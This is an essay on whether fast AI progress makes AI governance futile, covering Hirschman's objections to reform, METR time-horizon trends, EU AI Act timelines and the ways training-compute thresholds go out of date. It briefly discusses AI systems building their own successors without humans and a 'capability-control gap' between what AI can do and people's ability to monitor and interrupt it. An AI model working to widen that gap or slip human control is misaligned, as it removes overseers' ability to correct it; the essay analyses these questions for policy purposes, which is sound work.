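# Does rapid AI progress make governing AI futile?

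## What it means to say that governing AI is futile

AI governance is the body of laws, agency powers, treaties, standards and binding company commitments that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. Parliaments, regulators and companies have produced a good deal of it since 2023. AI models have improved so quickly in that time that some commentators and AI developers doubt that any of it can matter. The futility argument is that AI changes too fast for governance to affect the outcome. People who make this argument often mean different things by it, and evidence against one version may not refute another.

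### Who governs AI, and what they govern

Legislatures pass statutes such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk and puts stricter duties on the "high-risk" ones. Agencies turn statutes into detailed rules, inspect companies and fine them. Other public bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, mainly study powerful models and their risks. Courts decide who pays when an AI system does harm. States sign treaties, and companies make commitments of their own.

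Lawyers divide governance into hard and soft law. Hard law is binding, and a court or an agency can enforce it with a fine or an order to stop. Soft law covers guidelines, technical standards, declarations and pledges, which influence conduct but can't be enforced that way. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has committed to a waiting period of 14 days between training a new model and using it to improve later models, but no outsider can enforce this commitment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) compares the two versions.

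Most of the dispute concerns a handful of frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Capability means what an AI system can do, as measured by tests or by its effects in use. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so lawmakers often rely instead on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Training takes far more hardware than use does. Peter Barnett estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A government can therefore control training by watching a small number of very large data centres, but controlling use is much harder.

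Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which may then speed up the next round. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Worry about this loop has driven recent interest in pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for pacing and added that progress would still seem fast.

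### Nothing, too little, too late, or worse

A rule is futile if the outcome is the same with it as without it. Let O be the outcome someone cares about, for instance that the world gets through the arrival of very capable AI without a catastrophe, and let r be a rule. The effect of the rule is

Δ(r) = P(O with r) − P(O without r)

and the rule is futile when Δ(r) = 0. Governance as a whole is futile only if Δ(r) = 0 for every rule that somebody could actually adopt and enforce. This is a very strong claim. It covers rules that nobody has drafted yet. It also depends on the choice of O, since a rule might do nothing about whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) ever exists and still do a great deal about whether a hospital's diagnostic software works.

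Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, come closest to saying that governance changes nothing. They write for Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, and they hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". They point out that inventions tend to arrive once their prerequisites exist, often from several people at once. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. But the essay also allows that people may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use. So it treats as settled which technologies will exist, but not when they arrive, who owns them or how they may be used, and much of AI law is about those questions. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable",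 which makes sense only if people's choices can at least affect when the technology arrives.

Gould and Bostock make a different claim, that a particular rule changes too little. Using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they found that the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. During the wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Four months is some delay, but it is small compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had written could do good, and whether a delay is too little always depends on such a comparison. People who judge a rule too weak often want more governance. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and wants the companies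 to stop.

The claim that governing AI is futile can mean that it is already too late. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told US senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and software can cross the world at the press of a button. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes him as one of several industry witnesses who treated AI as unavoidable. Peter Barnett thinks it is not yet too late, but that governments could pass a "point of no return" without knowing it. He lists developments that he considers almost impossible to reverse, such as more efficient training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Deleting such a model would not solve the problem, because its developer might have no way to prove to other states that every copy was gone. Barnett uses the risk of passing that point to argue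 for acting quickly.

His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international halt. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, call its outlook fatalistic. That fits what the institute expects if governments do nothing, but it does not consider governing AI futile, because it thinks governments acting together could still prevent the disaster.

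Governance might also make things worse, so that Δ is negative, though anyone who argues this accepts that rules have effects. In one scenario described in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), some countries adopt safety rules, others don't, and development moves to wherever oversight is weakest. Another risk is capture. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation often reflects the interests of the regulated firms rather than the public, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists this among the main reasons for caution. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but one of them, Shengjia Zhao, also warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

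None of the four is the same as expecting failure. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) concludes that we should certainly try to regulate AI and that the attempt will probably fail. These conclusions are consistent. Suppose a treaty has one chance in ten of coming into force, and would then halve the risk of a catastrophe. The attempt would probably fail, but making it would still lower the expected risk by a twentieth.

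### Hirschman's three objections to reform

Arguments like this are much older than AI. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) found that opponents of civil rights, wider voting rights and the welfare state had raised the same three objections each time. His book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) made them well known. Perversity is the objection that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim, as when Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution would end in "an ignoble oligarchy". Futility is the objection that the reform will have no noticeable effect, because the deep structures of society will remain unchanged. Jeopardy is the objection that the reform, even if attractive, endangers an earlier, hard-won achievement.

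The claim that governing AI makes things worse is a version of what Hirschman called the perversity argument. His jeopardy argument has AI versions too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites McGinnis, who opposes regulating AI for existential risk now because he thinks it would obstruct progress that brings extraordinary benefits. But Hirschman used "jeopardy" only for threats to something already gained, and many of those benefits are still to come. The fear that regulation will make the United States lose its lead in AI fits his definition better.

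Hirschman's account of futility only partly fits the claim that governing AI is futile. The futility theorists he described thought society would stay the same whatever reformers did, a view he called a law of "no-motion", whereas people who call AI governance futile expect enormous change whatever anyone does. Their view is closer to an argument that Hirschman found among progressives, which John Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, describes as "the futility of seeking to impede the march of history". Both supporters and critics of the AI industry can think governance futile. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, some critical scholars of AI think its harms are so deeply embedded in society that reform is hopeless. Recognising a stock argument does not refute it, and Dunn points out that all three objections Hirschman identified can carry urgent warnings.

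Dunn also saw a weakness in the futility objection. The prospect that an action will have no important effect is discouraging, but it is a much weaker reason against acting than the prospect of harmful effects. A rule that did nothing would create some paperwork and take up some officials' time. An opponent therefore needs a second argument, and the obvious one is that the rule would cripple the industry.

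The claim that governing AI is futile conflicts with the claim that it would cripple the industry. Hirschman thought it difficult to call the same reform both useless and sharply counterproductive, and said that different critics usually make the two charges. Cass Sunstein, writing about Hirschman in The New York Review of Books, noted that opponents of gun control make both. If a rule crippled frontier developers, they would train fewer models, or weaker ones, or the same ones later. Each of these would change what AI can do at a given date, so the rule could not also leave everything as it was.

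A rule can be both very damaging and futile only if its effects at home differ from its effects worldwide. It might ruin the companies in the country that adopts it while rivals abroad build the same models at nearly the same time, leaving the worldwide outcome unchanged. The argument then depends on how fully and how quickly those rivals fill the gap, and no longer on the slowness of legislatures.

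In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes and disagrees with a passage in which Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". These two claims don't contradict each other, and neither means that a pause would be futile. "Infeasible" means that nobody will manage to impose a pause, and "undesirable" is a judgement on what a pause would do if somebody did.

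### The argument step by step

Put in full, the futility argument goes as follows.

1. AI capabilities change faster than anyone can make rules.
2. A rule written for earlier models fails on later ones.
3. Once AI speeds up AI research, too little time remains for any rule to matter.
4. Competition defeats whoever accepts restraint.
5. Therefore governance cannot change the outcome.

Some people take a further step:

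6. Therefore developers may proceed as they judge best.

The claim that technology outruns the law is called the pacing problem, and many people accept it for AI. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 81% of a European expert panel thought it likely or very likely that AI will move too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. Alan Rusbridger makes a similar argument in a newspaper article, *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*. However, his best examples show legislators who didn't understand what they were asking about, such as the senator who asked in 2018 how Facebook could make money from a free product. Those examples show a lack of knowledge rather than slowness, and a legislature can hire people who know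 more.

Compute thresholds are the usual example of rules that go out of date. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At either rate, a model that takes just over 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below a 10²⁶ threshold within a year.

The employees who signed the statement in *Pacing the Frontier* accept much of the premises about acceleration and competition but reject the conclusion that governing AI is futile. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They infer that governments should build the tools for pacing now. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the premise about competition. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that nations must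 drop safety oversight to win the AI race, and argues that dropping it harms their security.

Disproving one premise does limited damage to the argument, because three separate lines of reasoning lead to its conclusion, and a critic who proceeds premise by premise has to answer all of them. The first combines slow lawmaking with outdated rules. It needs both premises, since slow lawmaking does little harm if old rules keep working, and outdated rules do little harm if legislators can replace them in a week. The other two are acceleration and competition, either of which could produce the conclusion alone. If a critic proves that parliaments can act quickly, a believer in futility will reply that foreign rivals will overtake any country that does. If the rivals sign a treaty, the believer will reply that AI will be building its own successors before anyone ratifies it.

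A single rule that changes the outcome is enough to refute the futility argument, because its conclusion covers every feasible rule. The argument's premises, even if true, don't exclude such a rule. A law that makes developers pay for the harm their models do doesn't have to be rewritten when a new model appears. A rule already in force when AI research speeds up doesn't have to be made in the little time that remains. Those who hold back alone lose ground to competitors, but if all the main rivals accept the same limit, nobody loses ground to them by accepting it. Such a rule might still achieve less than its supporters want, but that is the "too little" claim, and settling it requires estimating how large the rule's effect would be.

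The five lines above are not enough to show that developers are free to do as they choose. That conclusion also requires a moral premise about what people may do when no law can make a difference, and a premise that developers' own restraint would be as ineffective as the law. If a company could change the outcome by waiting, it would still be responsible for deciding whether to wait, even if governments were weak.

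## Whether law is made more slowly than AI develops

The futility argument starts from the premise that AI capabilities change faster than anyone can make rules. Most people who repeat this premise have not measured either speed. Lawyers made the same comparison about other technologies long before ChatGPT and drew milder conclusions.

### The pacing problem and its critics

In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technical change in fields such as robotics and biotechnology had left regulators with a "pacing problem". Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, gave it three causes in an essay for The Bridge (2018): innovators combine chips, sensors, cloud storage and other components that keep getting cheaper; the public soon gets used to new products and won't let politicians take them away; and American government has accumulated so many fixes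 that it can barely adapt. Thierer also quoted the writer Larry Downes's "law" that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

One of Thierer's examples is the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s. He says the case dragged on until serious competition from the browsers Firefox and Chrome had made it moot. But Microsoft settled with the Justice Department in November 2001, before Firefox 1.0 came out in 2004 and Chrome in 2008.

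Thierer did not think governing technology was futile. He wanted agencies to rely more on soft law, because they can revise it quickly. In a follow-up essay for the blog Tech Liberation, he rejected the "hard" form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He pointed out that new technology also strengthens governments, as modern transport and communications did in the twentieth century.

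Tekla Emborg applied Marchant's idea to AI in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). She noted that the gap could be closed either by speeding up oversight or by slowing the technology down, and that AI companies had encouraged the belief that slowing down was impossible. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, contrasts rules that take years to make with AI that changes in months. It also does not call governance futile, and concludes that decisions made now will strongly influence which futures remain possible.

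Other scholars reject the idea that law and technology are in a race. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, has long criticised the "law lag" story, in which law trails behind science. In *Science at the Bar* (1995) she described American courts and science as shaping each other. In 1980, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a living bacterium. The biotechnology industry had hardly begun, and the ruling encouraged people to invest in it and helped decide what kind of industry would develop.

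In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar in Sydney, identified four problems behind the complaint that law has fallen behind. A new kind of conduct may need its own rule, or people may be unsure how an old rule applies to it. The old rule may also cover too much or too little, or it may have lost its purpose. A court or an agency can often clear up doubt about an old rule without waiting for a legislature, so the time it takes to pass a statute is a poor measure of how far behind the law is.

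These criticisms weaken the general claim that law always trails technology. But training a model that could help someone build a weapon is a new kind of conduct that may well need a new rule. In such cases, how quickly AI changes and how long a statute takes to pass still matter.

### How fast AI capabilities change

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the most widely quoted measure of AI's speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and for each model METR fits a curve of the form

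p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

where p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates from the results. The model's "50% time horizon" is the value of t at which p(t) is one half. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. It doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in two.

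In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 130.8 days, or a little over four months, since 2023. An older set of tasks gave an estimate of 165.3 days. Measured from 2019, the estimate was 196.5 days. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks hard enough for the best models.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

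The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Actual work may also be harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. The projected horizons, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

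Pretraining loss is a different measure of progress. It records how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen, before any further training for particular skills. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

and lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

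The steep line may partly reflect one company catching up. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the line might flatten again.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss also doesn't mean that capability is growing seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that loss doesn't depend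 on this stage. OpenAI's models therefore improved a good deal while its loss was falling slowly.

Other measures also show acceleration, though a smaller one where it has been quantified. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the AECI benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics and attributed it to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. So AI is improving very fast and its progress has probably sped up, but there is no agreed figure for how fast it is improving.

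### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of slow lawmaking. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its main duties had not taken effect five years later.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their version | 20 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its version | 26 |
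| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Latest date for those duties under the Commission's postponement plan | 79 |

The 2021 proposal covered AI systems with a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications. As Emborg noted, it did not define general-purpose AI, the category that includes ChatGPT and most other large language models. But Europe's governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT came out. A compromise text of November 2021 dealt with general-purpose systems, and the version that governments agreed in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, included rules for them. Much of the later delay was political. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding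 rules for the most general models, and the dispute continued into the last weeks of negotiation.

In November 2025, after the EU had spent more than three years making the law, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties. The main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, and the speed of AI had little to do with it. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date was August 2028.

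American states have moved faster. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. Senator Scott Wiener introduced a successor, SB 53, in January 2025. The governor signed the bill, which relied mainly on transparency, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after it was introduced and about 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in about a month in spring 2024, but the state postponed it in August 2025, before it had taken effect.

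The US Congress has passed much less. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs. This is partly due to the dysfunction that Thierer described. But a legislature that can't agree on whether to act would be just as stuck if AI weren't advancing. Law has no fixed speed to compare with AI's, because the same kind of institution can take a month or several years to act, depending mostly on how much its members agree and how urgent they think the matter is.

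### What a simple calculation hides

People often combine the two speeds into one number. If capability doubles every d months and a rule takes m months to make, then by the time the rule is ready capability has grown by a factor of

2^(m/d)

With d = 4 and m = 36, the factor is 2⁹, or 512. If AI could manage one-minute tasks when legislators started work, it could manage tasks of eight and a half hours by the time they finished. With m = 2, the factor is only about 1.4.

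A small change in d changes the result a lot, because d is in the exponent. The table shows the formula's results for METR's three estimates and for the round figure of four months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 2 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 8 times | 512 times |
| 130.8 days (since 2023, newer tasks) | 1.4 times | 6.9 times | about 330 times |
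| 165.3 days (since 2023, older tasks) | 1.3 times | 4.6 times | about 99 times |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 1.2 times | 3.6 times | about 48 times |

Changing the set of tasks alone raises the three-year figure from 99 to 330, though the choice between METR's estimates hardly matters for a rule that takes two months to make. CFG instead measures what goes into training rather than what the models can do. It multiplies the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly gain in efficiency and gets 12 to 15 times a year, which would be between 1,728 and 3,375 times over three years.

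A 512-fold increase in task length isn't a 512-fold increase in anything a regulator cares about. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Whether a model that does longer tasks is more dangerous depends on what the tasks are and who is using the model.

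The calculation also leaves out everything on the side of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "capability-control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) represents what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) represents the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them widens, which is the pacing problem. But neither quantity has an agreed measure, and the two share no common scale, so nobody can calculate the gap. The paper uses the formula as shorthand, and warns that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, because safeguards may have a margin to spare. A gap that stays the same may also be unsafe already.

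The number 512 therefore doesn't show whether a law will arrive too late. A large rise in capability may be harmless if existing safeguards are strong, while even a fast legislature could be too late if they are already too weak. The formula also leaves out the laws that constrain AI throughout the 36 months, including data protection law, copyright, product liability and criminal law.

### Capability, adoption and harm

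Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard advanced AI as transformative. But they think people focus too much on the speed of that improvement. They argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society more than any limit on capability will. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They want to study how to make trials faster and more efficient, whereas others treat the delay as either irrelevant or decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made the case at greater length in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

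If AI is adopted more slowly than its capabilities improve, governments have more time than capability charts suggest. Some of the relevant law already exists. Legislators wrote clinical-trial rules, for example, long before anyone used AI to design a drug. Where such rules slow adoption, governance is already affecting the outcome without new legislation.

Some adoption is very quick. Emborg points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years. But reorganising a hospital around a new tool is much harder than opening an account. Some harms also come faster than others. A cloned voice can deceive voters on the day somebody makes it, whereas the effects of AI on employment may take years to appear.

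One objection to Kapoor and his co-authors is that the most worrying use of AI doesn't require wide adoption. A frontier developer can use its newest model to speed up its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that AI had probably caused much of the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, EconoTimes reports, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

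Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations also supports this doubt. But even a model that can't write a good paper by itself can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments for people who choose the questions. So slow adoption may give legislators years to deal with AI in hospitals or courts, but it gives them no extra time to deal with what happens inside a handful of companies.

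Waiting for harm to appear also has a drawback. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody can foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, society depends on the technology and changing it is expensive. The dilemma adds to the pacing problem by implying that a faster legislature might only make its mistakes sooner, though Thierer regards it as little more than a restatement of that problem. A government that wants to act early also needs to find out early what AI is doing, and developers hold much of the best information.

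### Acting within days

Governments can move quickly when they already have the power to act. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew the service from Italy. ChatGPT returned in late April, after OpenAI added privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In January 2025 the same authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek ten days after the release of R1, the model that made it famous.

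On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law against calls with an "artificial" voice covers voices made by AI. This was the problem Bennett Moses describes of doubt about whether an old rule applies, and the agency settled it in 18 days. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it would have grown by about 11% in that time.

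Governments can also act quickly on the hardware that frontier developers depend on. On 26 August 2022 the US government told the chipmaker Nvidia that, with immediate effect, it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a modified chip that met the new limits, so acting quickly didn't guarantee that the order would work for long.

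Even legislatures can be quick in an emergency. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and the bill became law six days later. Members of Parliament had almost no time to examine it, which is one reason legislatures don't normally work this quickly.

In each of the AI cases, the authority used powers that a legislature had granted years earlier. Italy relied on the EU's data protection regulation, which had taken more than four years to pass and another two to take effect, all before the emergency began. Emborg proposed making AI law similarly quick to adapt by letting the Commission amend parts of the AI Act without the full legislative procedure. Elected bodies would lose some influence, though the European Parliament and national governments could still object to each change or take the power back.

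The final Act does give the Commission some powers of this kind. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, update the compute threshold used to identify the most powerful models, and have a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model already on the European market. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Europe's fastest powers over AI therefore don't cover most of the work of using AI models to build their successors.

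## Whether rules written for today's models fail on later ones

A law passed in time can still stop working once the technology changes. The futility argument's second premise is that this happens to AI rules in general. Some AI rules have become outdated within a few years. How quickly this happens depends on which features of AI a rule relies on and how easy the rule is to correct.

### Collingridge's answer to his own dilemma

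David Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its harms, which can sound like a reason to give up on governing AI. His example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee smog or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time people understood those effects, whole economies depended on cars.

Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his argument. He thought people were bound to make mistakes about new technology, but instead of inaction he recommended favouring decisions that they could easily correct. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that he meant decisions whose errors come to light quickly, do little damage and cost little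 to undo. Collingridge also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to be wary of projects with long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A data centre for training frontier models has most of these features.

Croy objected that making mistakes easy to correct costs money. To decide how much to spend, people must predict how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, which Collingridge had said they couldn't do. Croy thought that with most technologies, people are somewhere between knowing nothing and knowing too late. This seems true of AI. Nobody can list what models will be able to do in two years, but lawmakers can be fairly sure that today's abilities will get cheaper, and they can avoid rules that assume otherwise.

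Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, says that history clearly refutes the extreme form of the dilemma, which implies that controlling technology is futile. He finds that control has worked best where people already understood how the harm came about, or where a few competent organisations ran the dangerous facilities. It has been hardest for loosely defined technologies with many uses, and he counts AI among them. But frontier models are trained in a few large data centres, so their training looks more like the easier cases.

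### Why regulators chose training compute

Compute thresholds are the clearest example of an AI rule that can go out of date. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The revoked US order required developers to report on training, security and safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

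Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why regulators chose to measure training compute. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take about 1,000 chips a year, and 10²⁶ would take about 10,000 chips a year. Only a well-funded company can pay for this. The company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a cloud provider can check that number without learning the model's design.

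Compute also tracked capability, because of what researchers call scaling laws. While companies improved their models mainly by pretraining them on more text with more chips, a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) fell in a regular way. In its simplest form the law is

L = a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, and a and b are positive numbers that researchers estimate from earlier models. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same fraction, 10^(−b). Lower loss usually meant a more capable model, though particular skills were much harder to predict.

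Heim and Koessler meant the threshold to be an initial filter that picks out models for closer inspection. Tests of the model itself, not the threshold, would then determine which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that limits on compute, capability and risk have different functions and can't replace one another. If a filter catches a harmless model, the model's developer has to do some unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and changes in AI have made such misses more likely.

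### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability. If the amount falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C₀ operations today will drop below a threshold T after

t = log(C₀ / T) / log(g)

years. Peter Barnett's range for g was 3 to 60. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would therefore drop below the EU's line in about two years at the slow rate, and in about seven months at the fast one.

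Companies are also training bigger models, so more models cross a fixed threshold. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), the American legal scholars Gregory Dickinson and Kevin Frazier raise this complaint about California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. They say thresholds meant for the very largest models already cover, or soon will cover, many more than lawmakers intended. Raising the threshold would fix that but also exempt more cheap, capable models. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to raise the threshold and reasons to lower it, and no single number can satisfy both.

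Reasoning at run time is a bigger problem for these rules. A model can become more capable after training if it spends more computation on each question, for example by working through many steps or trying many answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in run-time compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations gets 10,000 times its usual run-time compute, the sum is

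24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

so it performs almost like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, without crossing either threshold.

Ord notes that many techniques for extending a model's reasoning stop helping after a certain point, and that extra reasoning helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, a company can also run only a hundredth as many copies of the model at once. Ord thinks this limit could give people time to study the first human-level systems before they transform society.

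A third change is distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared small models trained on written-out reasoning with others given ordinary instruction training. On open-ended tasks, training on reasoning was the better use of compute for models with at least 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models tended to produce long, wrong chains of reasoning.

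A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives 15 trillion tokens as a typical figure for leading models at the time. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that much text would take 6.3 × 10²³ operations, about a sixteenth of the EU's threshold. The AI Act's preamble says the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data, but it doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the model that generated the data.

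According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), only one of the criteria the EU AI Act lists concerns compute, and the Commission can use the others to designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Caputo expects the threshold to matter most in practice, because a small office can't examine every model that might qualify.

### What regulators lose, and what could replace it

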